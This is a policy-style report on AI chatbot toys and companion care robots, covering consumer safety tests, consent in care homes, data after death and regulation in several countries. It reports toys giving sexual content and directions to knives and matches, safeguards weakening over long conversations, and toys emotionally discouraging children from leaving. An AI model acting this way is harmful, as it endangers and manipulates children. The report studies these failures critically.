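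All three toys told the researchers where to find dangerous objects, such as matches, knives or plastic bags. Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* reports that Miko 3 did so when the researchers had set the user's age to five. Kumma also discussed sex at length and introduced ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. Two of the toys at times discouraged the researchers from leaving, though it is unclear how often.

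In December 2025, the group published results for more toys, including a plastic bunny from Alilo. The group conceded that a child might be unlikely to use one of its test words, "kink", but said that children pick up such terms from older siblings or at school, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

The group tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) names two that gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. One was the Alilo bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three. The other, a $120 panda from GoLabs, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Three of the seven toys had also featured the year before.

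| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Discussed sex at length and explained how to light a match | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo bunny | Discussed sex | Discussed sex again and suggested where to find bleach, batteries and knives |
| Grok | Told researchers where to find dangerous objects | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |

The makers' responses help explain the difference between Kumma and the bunny. FoloToy suspended sales, audited the toy's safety and changed it. OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, temporarily suspended FoloToy. In the December 2025 test, Kumma still explained how to light a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. A year after the first test, it did much better. Alilo had promised a "rigorous" review in 2025, but its bunny failed again. Makers can evidently improve a toy a lot, but parents can't tell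 from a promise whether they have done so.

Retailers can act faster than manufacturers. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show they are safe. Amazon first replied that its sellers had to obey the law. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that by 3 December, Amazon was removing many of them and introducing stricter checks.

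### Limits that weaken in a long conversation

The toys that failed in 2026 became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma's worst answers in 2025 also came in conversations of more than ten minutes, according to The National (2025). Gamepressure quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions.

This is partly a problem of adaptation. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, which is how a toy can follow a child's interest from dinosaurs to volcanoes. But as the conversation grows, the maker's opening instructions become a smaller part of the text the model responds to. An answer that goes slightly too far can also make the next one more likely to do so. A child who keeps asking "why?" may therefore weaken the toy's limits without trying to.

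A separate filter that reads only the toy's latest reply would not weaken in this way, so it could block a list of places to find knives as reliably after an hour as after a minute. However, it might miss a harmless-looking "yes, try it" in answer to a dangerous question, so it would need to read the question too. A maker could also have the toy end each conversation after ten minutes and start a new one, though this would interrupt a happy child.

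Some failures are unrelated to length. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* describes a BBC test in which somebody asked a teddy bear how babies are made. The toy apparently misheard this as a dangerous request, which it should refuse, and answered, "I can't help with killing you."

### Flattery and reluctant goodbyes

A toy that learns to please a child may also learn to keep the child playing. Suppose its maker trains it to increase the minutes a child plays. When a child says it is bedtime, a cheerful goodbye adds no playing time. If a sad reply persuades one child in four to stay for another eight minutes, it adds two minutes on average, so the toy would learn to give sad replies. The consumer tests do not show that any toy learned its protests through such training. A maker may have written them into the toy's character, or the language model may have copied how people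 talk when a friend leaves. The child faces the same pressure whatever the cause, so a toy should accept every goodbye, even if the child seems to enjoy being missed.

Sometimes a toy directs a child without any such pressure. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, who named their talking toy Gremmy and put it to bed beside their other stuffed animals. They laughed with it, and one later mentioned something it had taught her. But when its battery ran down, it told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house alone. Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that a toy should send the child to a trusted adult at such moments. That would also be a good response when a child asks about matches.

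Researchers at the University of Washington watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three Curio toys over two sessions. The children began by asking the toys' names and testing what they could do. They were pleased when a toy said its favourite number was seven, and disappointed that tickling its toes did nothing. The toys often answered harder questions badly, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then called the toys ugly and evil and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

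The children also filled in comic panels about what might happen if they kept playing. Aayushi Dangol, who helped lead the study, warned parents that such toys can give wrong answers, flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment. Two sessions are too few to show whether a child would become attached, and children in a group on a university campus may be bolder than a child alone at bedtime.

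The sessions show that children don't simply accept whatever a toy says. They also help answer the objection that adult testers provoke toys in ways children never would. Children probably wouldn't use the word "kink" with a toy, but those who get bored and start insulting it will also test its limits to some extent.

### From an alarming answer to a rate

*Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children in a January 2026 assessment by the non-profit Common Sense Media. The assessment shows that these toys can give unsuitable responses, but the proportion depends on what the testers asked and may differ at home. Common Sense Media advises against these toys for children under five and urges "extreme caution" from 6 to 13, according to *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein,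 2026).

A child who talks to a toy all day is likely to hear unsuitable replies even if they are rare. If one reply in 200 were unsuitable and failures were independent, a child who heard 100 replies a day would have about a 39% chance of hearing at least one on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. Tests can also miss rare failures. A toy that gave an unsuitable reply 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test replies without one.

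It is even harder to estimate a rate from the Moxie videos. Embodied claimed to have reached tens of thousands of families, while Yang and colleagues found 11 relevant videos. Parents are more likely to film a sobbing child than one who goes off to play, so the videos probably exaggerate how upset the typical child was. But they could also miss some distressed children, because some parents would never post such a video and a child who became quiet and withdrawn would not have made a striking one. Earlier praise for the robot may have been selective too. Engadget's reviewer, in *Living with Moxie, the robot companion for kids*, found no complaints online but noted that nothing stopped Embodied from suppressing bad reviews.

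Little other research fills the gap. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI, of which only 5.26% (consistent with two of 38) examined relationships and attachment.

Researchers could estimate how often toys fail by taking a random sample of ordinary conversations from many homes, including homes where nobody had complained. They could also ask the same families whether the toy had helped, and how the child reacted if it broke or its maker closed. But researchers would have to read or hear what children say in their bedrooms, so parents would have to agree, and the children should have a chance to refuse.

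## Consent and supervision inside homes, clinics and care facilities

Who can agree to a robot is often less clear in a care home than in a family, because a resident who signed a form in March may no longer understand it in October. People must also keep making decisions about a robot that adapts long after somebody has agreed to its arrival, since its value profile keeps changing. Leineweber and colleagues report that nobody has yet developed relevant standards for social robots in care settings, and that it remains unsettled who should decide for people with cognitive impairments. Most of the practical advice comes from national ethics bodies.

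### Who may change the profile

The user has the best claim to control the profile because she lives with the results. *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), by Austria's Bioethics Commission, discusses a robot that takes fattening food away from someone or stops them pouring a third glass of wine. For the commission, the crucial question is whether the person agreed to the restriction and can change it. But a user with dementia may not understand what a setting does. The commission adds that people can refuse a robot more easily at home than in an institution, where the pressure to accept grows once robots are everywhere.

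A proxy may remember what the user cared about before she fell ill, but proxies also have interests of their own and can disagree with one another. If Ruth, the resident with early dementia, had a son who wanted fewer reports while her daughter Helen wanted more, the robot could not follow both. When a person can't give informed consent, the German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) proposes drawing on the opinions of relatives, nursing staff and doctors to judge what she would presumably want. Consulting them all is slower, but it makes it harder for one determined relative to get their way.

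Clinical staff know which missed doses are dangerous, and they are on duty overnight. But they can't tell from this how much Ruth minds Helen hearing about a missed dose, and every setting on the robot also affects their own workload.

The manufacturer has to choose a robot's default settings, and it may need to correct a dangerous fault in every robot at once. Surveys can help it choose the defaults. In one cited by the German Ethics Council, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, and half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. Even the more popular default would therefore lack the approval of a quarter of respondents. The manufacturer's need for profit can also conflict with patients' interests, and *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats this conflict as one of three main trade-offs in care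 robotics.

Dividing control by type of decision makes sense. Ruth could decide when the robot enters and what it tells Helen, while a nurse supplies medical facts, such as which tablets matter most. Helen could propose changes, and the manufacturer could repair faults but not reorder anyone's priorities. Any change that someone else makes to Ruth's profile could lapse after four weeks, returning the robot to the priorities she chose, unless a staff member has talked to her and renewed it. Letting changes lapse is safe only if safeguards such as reporting missed insulin never do.

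### What a person can still agree to

People rarely lose the ability to make every kind of decision at once. A woman who cannot follow an explanation of remote data storage may still know whether she wants a robot seal on her lap. Staff should therefore ask people separately whether they want the robot with them, what it may record and share, and which priorities it should act on.

The German Ethics Council wants care homes to tell people, before they move in, what technology is used there, what the alternatives are, and what would happen if they refused the technology. It also recommends discussing robots when planning a person's future care. Many people can still decide for themselves at these stages, but staff also need ways to find out what residents want later on.

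**Consent at each session** works well when a robot is brought in for visits. Hung, Wong and colleagues brought LOVOT robots to a Canadian care home for four weekly sessions, and 36 residents took part. Each visit is a natural time to ask residents whether they want to join in. A robot that stays on a bedside table has no sessions, so staff would have to choose a time to ask, perhaps by checking every morning whether to switch it on. A person should ask, since a robot can sway the answer. Even then, a resident may say yes out of politeness.

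Recognising **refusal shown by behaviour** protects people who can no longer say no. A resident may push the robot away, stiffen or stop eating when it is near. Interpreting these signs requires someone who knows the resident, because a person who turns to the wall every afternoon is not necessarily rejecting the robot. Stillness does not count as agreement, because someone who cannot move may be unable to turn away. The German Ethics Council wants continual checks on whether people feel at ease with the technology. A workable rule might be that one clear sign of distress ends the session, and signs on three different days suspend the arrangement until somebody has reviewed it.

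**A child's assent** is her own agreement, given in addition to a parent's permission. A five-year-old can agree to play with a robot, but she cannot meaningfully agree to what may happen to her data decades later. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer keeps a user's records until a larger company buys the manufacturer and merges the records with its own file on the user, who is by then 30. Parents should therefore agree only to short storage, and the child should be able to choose again as she grows up.

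Parents sometimes overrule a child who refuses treatment, but it is hard to justify doing so when the child objects only to the robot. Judging by the DREAM trials of autism therapy, a child who dislikes the robot can do the same exercises with a person and probably lose little.

**Advance instructions** let a person decide before dementia takes away the ability. They are most useful when they include the person's reasons, because nobody can foresee which robots a care home will have in five years.

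### A resident who once refused robots

In another invented case, Walter wrote soon after his diagnosis that he never wanted a robot. Four years later, he picks up another resident's robot dog, hums to it and looks for it after lunch. Staff wonder whether to give him one of his own.

If they ask Walter each day, he says yes. Nothing in his behaviour suggests refusal, and his son is happy to give permission, so an arrangement modelled on a child's assent would also allow the dog. Of the four, only the written instruction forbids the dog, but it is also the only one Walter gave when he fully understood the question.

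Philosophers have argued over similar conflicts with higher stakes, such as whether to treat a life-threatening illness. Ronald Dworkin held in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that people's competent wishes about the kind of life they want keep their authority after they develop dementia. Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the person who exists now to the opinions of someone who could not know what dementia would be like. Agnieszka Jaworska later argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things as well as enjoy them. If Walter says that the dog needs looking after and is upset when someone handles it roughly, his attachment to it may be more than a passing pleasure.

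Under the German Ethics Council's standard, others should judge a person's subjective well-being according to that person's presumed wishes. Walter's subjective well-being and his presumed wishes conflict, so the standard does not settle his case.

His reasons for refusing matter more than the refusal alone. If he feared being recorded, staff can offer a robot dog without a microphone. If he feared that a robot would replace his son's visits, they can check whether his son visits less often. But he may have thought it degrading for a grown man to fuss over a machine, which no design change can fix.

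Even then, it seems better to let him have the dog. Taking it away would hurt him for the sake of an opinion he no longer remembers, and the stakes are low. Staff should still respect his old view by not showing him off to visitors or photographing him with the dog for the home's brochure. His pleasure in stroking it also doesn't mean he agrees to share his data. If the home wanted a robot that reports on him to his son, it should respect his written refusal.

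### Supervision from arrival to removal

The German Ethics Council wants staff and the person concerned to consider together how a robot would change that person's life before it arrives. It also wants sufficient evidence that a type of robot improves care before it becomes standard. The *Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care*, from a German citizens' conference, similarly supports using social robots only if they have proven value for both the carer and the person receiving care. The research project E-cARE organised the conference but left the wording of the demands to the citizens. Few robots would clearly meet the standard of proven value on the available trial evidence.

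The council says that once the robot is in use, it should always be clear which institutions or people are responsible for its proper use. It does not require a named member of staff, but naming one would help a night nurse who notices the robot nagging Ruth know whom to tell. The council also expects care homes to make sure that there is still a professional reason for using each robot. Leineweber and colleagues recommend periodic reassessment because people's interests change with experience. The council sets no interval, but reviewing a value profile every three months would be reasonable, with an extra review after a bereavement or hospital stay.

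Alerts pass a decision to a person when it arises. The Bioethics Commission describes research on a simple remote monitoring system, which found that older people's safety depended on cooperation between them, their relatives and their carers. The system reduced this cooperation to automatically recording dangers, and attempts to chat with the people at the monitoring centre were discouraged. If Ruth misses a tablet, the robot should therefore talk with her about it as well as alert the nurse.

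When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the robot detected and why it acted. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would keep a timed record of a robot's sensor data and internal decisions. For a robot that adapts, the record would also have to include the value profile and software version in use at the time, because an update made after a fall, for example, may change how the robot behaves.

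Staff may have good reasons to distrust such a log. Leineweber and colleagues note that managers could use robots to monitor carers' performance. If a nurse expects the log to count against her, she may switch the robot off before difficult moments. Allowing access to the log only for investigating incidents would reduce that fear, though residents also need a way to complain about bad care that the robot has recorded.

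Finally, somebody has to plan the robot's removal. For Andriella and colleagues, this includes deleting or archiving the user's data and the models learned from it, making sure that personalised behaviour doesn't persist by accident, and supporting people who have grown attached to the robot. Leftover personalised behaviour is easy to overlook. If a care home passes Ruth's robot to the next resident without clearing her profile, the robot will withhold information from his daughter as if he had asked it to.

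Some of these schemes already exist in practice, while others are only recommendations.

| Scheme | Progress |
|---|---|
| Alerts to staff or relatives | In commercial use, for example with ElliQ and Hyodol |
| A person who checks the robot's decisions as it works | Tried in the DREAM autism clinic, where a second therapist corrected the robot |
| Assessment before introduction | Researchers screen people for studies; ethics bodies recommend assessment in ordinary care |
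| Planned removal | Small steps in studies, such as the photographs that Pepper's users received |
| Regular review of a value profile | On paper |
| Ethical black box | A research proposal, not routine equipment in care |

Private homes are harder to supervise because a relative may be the only person who sees the robot at work. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers calls Britain's approach to home care robots fragmented. Its report *Automating the Home* makes nine recommendations, including new national guidelines on ethics and consent, according to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*.

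Canada's National Institute on Ageing (NIA) says its forthcoming *Will Robots be Helpful for Ageing Well?* will make recommendations for policy and practice across care settings. The web page gives no publication date, but the file name suggests 8 December 2026. The recommendations will be welcome because the Austrian and German opinions date from before language models let robots converse freely.

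### The cost in staff time

All this takes time that care homes may not have. Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, notes that an Australian royal commission acknowledged understaffing and substandard care and recommended that the government promote assistive technology. If robots go to the homes with the fewest staff, they will get the weakest supervision.

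A rough calculation shows which parts of supervision cost most. Imagine a home with 60 robots, one for each resident:

- A 20-minute review of each profile every three months takes 80 hours a year.
- Asking each resident every morning whether they want the robot on, at a minute each, takes 365 hours.
- Two alerts per robot per day, at three minutes each, take 2,190 hours, which is more than one full-time job.

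Based on these invented figures, a home would probably save little time by skipping reviews and more by reducing unnecessary alerts. Cutting alerts to one per robot every two days would bring the time they take down to about 550 hours, and a good review might achieve much of that reduction by identifying alerts nobody needs.

Robots also create work that sellers leave out of their pitches. Leineweber and colleagues mention cleaning the devices, training staff and arranging support for technology that its maker has abandoned. The Bioethics Commission cites a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a hospital robot that carried food, linen and samples. The robot saved other departments from moving carts, but one interviewee said that some of this work had shifted to the ward, which got no extra staff for it. A care home should therefore ask who will supervise the robot before counting any savings. The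 commission wanted studies to check the promised savings.

Busy staff may also adapt a robot to their own convenience, for example by having it chat longer with residents who ring the bell often. This is easier to spot across many residents than from any one change. Suppose a home loses a night nurse, and within a month 25 of its 60 profiles shift towards fewer night-time reports while only two shift the other way. So many residents probably didn't change their values at once. Someone who doesn't work on the wards should look for such patterns, although they may have an innocent cause, such as a software update.

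In the press release for its opinion, the German Ethics Council (2020) opposed using robots merely to maximise efficiency, or against the will of people receiving care or their carers. Giving carers a say is fair, since they have to work around the robot, but it could let a nurse who dislikes robots stop Ruth from having one she wants. A facility could instead let the nurse decline to operate the robot and have a colleague do it.

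### What the robot remembers

A robot has to know a good deal about Ruth to respect her wishes, but that knowledge can sometimes give her more privacy. The Bioethics Commission, borrowing a distinction from Ienca and colleagues, counts control over one's space, freedom from unwanted reminders and alarms, and freedom from interference in decisions as parts of privacy, along with control over information. A robot that has recorded when Ruth naps can stop waking her. She might gladly accept that exchange and still refuse to let the robot listen to her telephone calls.

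The commission would have robots record only what a task strictly requires, keep it for a limited time and restrict access to it. A value profile can meet much of this requirement, because an entry such as "does not want Helen told about visitors" can guide the robot without a record of the conversation it came from. But once the recording is deleted, nobody can check the entry against what was said. The robot could keep the recording until Ruth or a member of staff confirms the entry, but for no more than 30 days.

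The German Ethics Council observes that consistent supervision of a robot generally means giving more people access to its data. A reviewer should therefore start with the profile and the list of actions, and open a recorded conversation only to resolve a specific doubt.

In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), people discussing robots for well-being asked who would own the robot, who could see its data and how users could know that it would act in their best interests. One suggested anonymising the more sensitive data, which would be difficult for a personal robot because a profile that no longer identifies Ruth can't guide the robot in her room. The study also cites Villaronga and colleagues' warning that truly erasing someone's data may be impossible once a company has used it to train a model. Keeping the profile separate from any training data would at least make the profile easy to delete.

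Other people's privacy is also at stake. In another hypothetical case from Sedenberg and colleagues, an old man has gone to bed and his children are discussing how to clear out his house after he dies. One of them strokes his robot pet and accidentally switches it on. The children have not agreed to be recorded, and their father might be deeply hurt to hear the recording.

### After the user dies

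A companion robot's records can outlast its user. In October 2026, Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, was running a study with older people on what should happen to companion robots, and the secrets they hold, after their owners die. Xie told Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, "We don't know the answers."

People are unlikely to agree on a single default for what happens to a robot's records after its user dies. *From Personal Data to Digital Legacy* (2021) cites a survey of technology users in Israel about their email, social media and stored files. Between 45 and 50% wanted someone to have full access after their death, 31 to 36% wanted nobody to have any, and about a fifth preferred partial access. Giving the family everything by default would go against the wishes of about half of these people, and deleting everything would go against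 the wishes of about two thirds. A robot's records may be even more sensitive, because they can include remarks the user never chose to write down.

*Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) proposes three principles for chatbots that could also apply to robots. Companies should be able to prove that they have deleted a dead person's data and removed its influence on their models. The person's named heirs should be able to transfer or delete the data. Companies should use the data only for purposes the person agreed to. In practice, companies mostly handle a dead person's data by managing their account.

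The law offers little protection by default. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) points out that European data protection rules do not cover the dead. The paper, which discusses programs that imitate dead people, also notes that someone might let relatives read their diary but not want a machine to compose new statements from it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, whom it cites, would require consent from the person while alive, or at least from the next of kin. The latter would be a poor substitute for Ruth's own consent, because her next of kin is Helen, from whom she wanted to keep some things private.

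Staff should ask Ruth specific questions while she can still answer. She might want Helen to have the songs and her childhood stories but not what she said about her visitors. Her wishes would still need one exception. If she died after a fall, deleting everything that night would destroy the evidence of whether the robot called for help. The home should seal the log of her last days, let only investigators open it, and delete it when they finish.

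## Laws and technical standards

When money is short, a care home can drop voluntary reviews of its robots' value profiles more easily than reviews required by law. But lawmakers have mostly written rules for machines, medical devices, toys or chatbots, and a companion robot that learns a person's values can fit several of these categories or none.

### Manipulation, disclosure and emotion recognition in Europe

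The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and requires transparency from many others. National authorities enforce most of it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

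Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the maker did not intend this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

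A robot could well break the ban if it learned that Ruth, the care-home resident with early dementia, gives in the third time it pleads with her, and then used this to sell her services she can't afford. A robot that says it missed her and keeps her talking for ten more minutes probably would not, because the harm is too small. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, which matters for emotional dependence, but somebody would still have to show that the robot had caused it.

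Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm COBALT notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay it. The maker can skip the notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI system, but under the preamble, the maker should take account of age and disability when the system is meant for people who are vulnerable for those reasons. The maker of a robot for people with dementia therefore shouldn't assume that a plastic face will make it obvious to them.

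This duty does little against emotional deception. The notice has to come by the first interaction, and nothing requires the robot to repeat it, although Ruth may have forgotten it by supper. A robot can also tell her that it is an AI and still mislead her by saying it has waited for her all day.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It therefore applies to a robot that concludes Ruth is sad from a tremble in her voice, but not to one that concludes this from a transcript of her words, even if she minds both equally.

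For systems that fit the definition, three rules apply:

- In workplaces and schools, the Act bans inferring emotions except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so a robot that reads residents' faces must not do the same to the nurses.
- Elsewhere, whoever uses the system must tell the people exposed to it. This duty began in August 2026.
- Emotion recognition becomes high-risk on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

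The maker of a high-risk system must assess its risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people. Building a value profile almost certainly counts as profiling, but it does not by itself put a robot on the list. A robot that learned everything Ruth cares about from her words alone would not become high-risk for that reason.

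Makers also lack detailed tests to follow. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on how companies manage quality, and were still developing the others.

### Robots as machinery or medical devices

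The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). National authorities will enforce it. Most of it concerns crushing, cutting and other physical dangers, but some of its requirements suit social robots well. Makers must take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine can cause. A machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way its operators can understand.

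Lio, a padded arm on wheels, is clearly a machine in this sense. A tabletop robot with a swivelling head is a doubtful case, because the regulation excludes many household appliances and information technology products that come under other electrical safety laws. The rule on psychological stress therefore applies to a robot that carries laundry but may not apply to the robot people are most likely to confide in.

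The 2026 amendments also removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements are in place, makers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, once enough of them exist.

Those requirements will cover only AI that affects safety. Under the amended AI Act, software has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant only to assist users or make things more convenient does not count. Collision avoidance has a safety function, and a fall alarm probably does too. The software that decides whether to tell Helen, Ruth's daughter, about a visitor does not.

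Medicine reminders could fall inside or outside the high-risk class, which gives a company a reason to advertise them as a convenience. That may not keep a regulated product out of the class, since Paul, Weiss note that classification can depend on realistic failures as well as the stated purpose.

Whether a robot is a medical device also depends on its purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, fully applicable since 2021, covers robots whose makers intend them to diagnose, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease, injury or disability. Regulators judge this intention from the label, instructions and advertising. Two identical robot seals can therefore differ in legal status if one maker promises less agitation in dementia and the other promises companionship. A robot that alerts clinicians to signs of decline, as ElliQ reportedly can, is closer to being a medical device than one that only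 chats.

A medical device needs clinical evidence, and an independent body must assess all but the lowest-risk kinds. If such a device relies on AI, it will usually also be high-risk under the AI Act from 2 August 2028. The United States takes the same approach. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated Paro as a medical device since 2009 but leaves most low-risk "general wellness" products alone.

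These rules suit a robot that coaches stroke patients and whose maker wants to claim that it works. They cover few companion robots, even though the customers may be just as ill, because a company can avoid the expense of clinical evidence by making no medical claim.

### The toy bans in New York and California

American states have gone further than the EU to protect children. California's governor approved a ban on toys with companion chatbots on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), which reproduces the law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar ban on 24 November. The official text is the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

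| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |
| Toys covered | For play by children under 16 | For play by children aged 12 or under |
| Who can go to court | A person injured by a violation | The state attorney general, without proof of injury |
| What they can seek | An injunction and damages | An injunction and up to $15,000 per day for each violation |

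Both laws forbid making and selling these toys, but neither requires families to give up toys they already own. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story* confirms that owning or using one in New York remains legal. The ban also does not stop a company from running the servers for toys it has already sold, so a panda bought this December can keep talking for as long as its maker supports it.

New York's text contains no exemptions for schools, clinics or toys that pass a safety test, but its definitions limit what it covers. A "children's toy" is a product meant for a child of 12 or under to play with, which probably excludes a NAO robot sold to an autism clinic. Moxie would be much harder to exclude, since it was a playful companion for children aged 5 to 10. Relabelling such a robot as educational equipment would not necessarily exempt it, because the federal definition also depends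 on how the product is advertised and what consumers commonly take it for.

The ban applies only if the toy also contains an "AI companion", which New York defines as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Adaptation is therefore part of what makes a toy illegal. A toy whose memory of the child was erased whenever it was switched off might be lawful, even if it told her where to find matches. The ban does more to address attachment than to address the dangerous answers found in the consumer tests.

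The law forbids any person to sell these toys, and Hughes reports that it covers both online and physical shops. But the enforcement clause lets the attorney general bring an action against an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A court may have to decide whether a shop "provides" the AI companion when it sells the toy in a sealed box.

### American rules on AI companions

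Other state laws regulate the conversation itself, whatever the product looks like. New York's rules on AI companions have been in effect since November 2025. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, for example by referring the user to a crisis centre. They must also notify users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (only one opening notice a day is required) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

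New York's definition doesn't require a screen, so it should cover a robot that remembers its user and asks how she feels. Repeating the notice every three hours suits a teenager who spends an evening on an app. But Ruth talks to her robot for ten minutes at a time, so she might hear one notice at breakfast and no more until the next day.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human, or if the operator knows the user is a child. Hardly any reasonable person would think a lamp-shaped robot is human, so its maker owes Ruth no such notice, however confused she is. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the text of the law reproduced by the law firm Sidley.

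SB 243 does not mention robots either, but one of its exclusions helps to settle whether it covers them. The law excludes stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, provided they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor are likely to provoke emotional responses. A robot that does either cannot use that exclusion. Yang and colleagues objected in 2025 that the California and New York measures were mainly about chatbots and did not account for the stronger attachment that a body can create. The toy bans partly answer this objection for children, but it still holds for adults.

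New York added a stricter law for minors in October 2026. Companies must check users' ages and keep minors away from features that simulate emotional relationships or use personal information to foster engagement, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The law takes effect 180 days after its enactment (Hoodline, 2026), in spring 2027. The limit on using personal information directly affects how robots may adapt to children. A robot may presumably remember that a boy likes volcanoes to help explain science to him, but not to keep him from going to bed. Outsiders will find it hard to tell for which purpose a robot is using the information.

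California passed limits on children's chatbot sessions in September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). No comparable state rule protects older adults from features that foster dependence.

Federal regulators cover parts of the problem. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals mostly with physical dangers, such as small parts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces children's privacy law, and in 2025 it acted against the robot toy maker Apitor over the collection of children's location data without parental consent. The FTC can also pursue deceptive advertising, so a company that claimed its robot had real emotions would risk enforcement action. It is much less clear whether a robot's own affectionate remarks could count as deceptive.

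The White House has tried to limit state regulation of AI. ABA Journal describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A framework for Congress followed in March 2026. According to the Toy Association, which represents toy makers, it aims both to strengthen protection for minors and to reduce state-by-state rules. The first aim makes state bans on AI toys awkward for the administration to challenge. A bill on AI toys has been introduced in Congress, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*, and one in Maryland died.

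### China, Japan and South Korea

The most detailed proposals on emotional dependence came from China. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. A companion robot that converses would plausibly be such a service. The version published for comment, which may differ from the final wording, would have required providers to:

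- avoid making it a goal to replace social contact or to encourage dependence
- remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- let users leave easily, without trying to keep them talking
- have a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide
- help older users to name an emergency contact
- give notice before withdrawing a feature

The draft also barred services from imitating an older user's relatives. This would rule out a robot that soothed a widow in her late husband's voice, though some families would want one and it might calm some people with dementia. The reminder to take a break makes less sense for a person who can't leave her room and has nobody else to talk to.

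South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI. This duty would cover Hyodol's doll when it talks through ChatGPT, but it does not address the doll's dependent character. The science ministry can impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjust.

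Japan relies more on encouragement. Its government lists kinds of care technology it wants companies to develop and helps care facilities pay for them. Yang and colleagues describe Japan's AI Promotion Act as favouring innovation and voluntary compliance. A facility can refuse to buy a robot that deceives its residents, but the Act gives residents few rights they can enforce.

### Voluntary standards for designers

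Technical standards are agreed documents that companies can choose to follow. They become binding only if a law or a contract requires them.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers the safety of three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry one. A companion robot that never leaves the table fits none of these types well, and the standard excludes toys and medical devices. It covers stress and wrong autonomous decisions as well as collisions and battery faults. A designer can use it to stop a robot from knocking a user over, but it gives almost no guidance on whether the robot may claim to love that user. ISO has been working on a successor with a wider scope.

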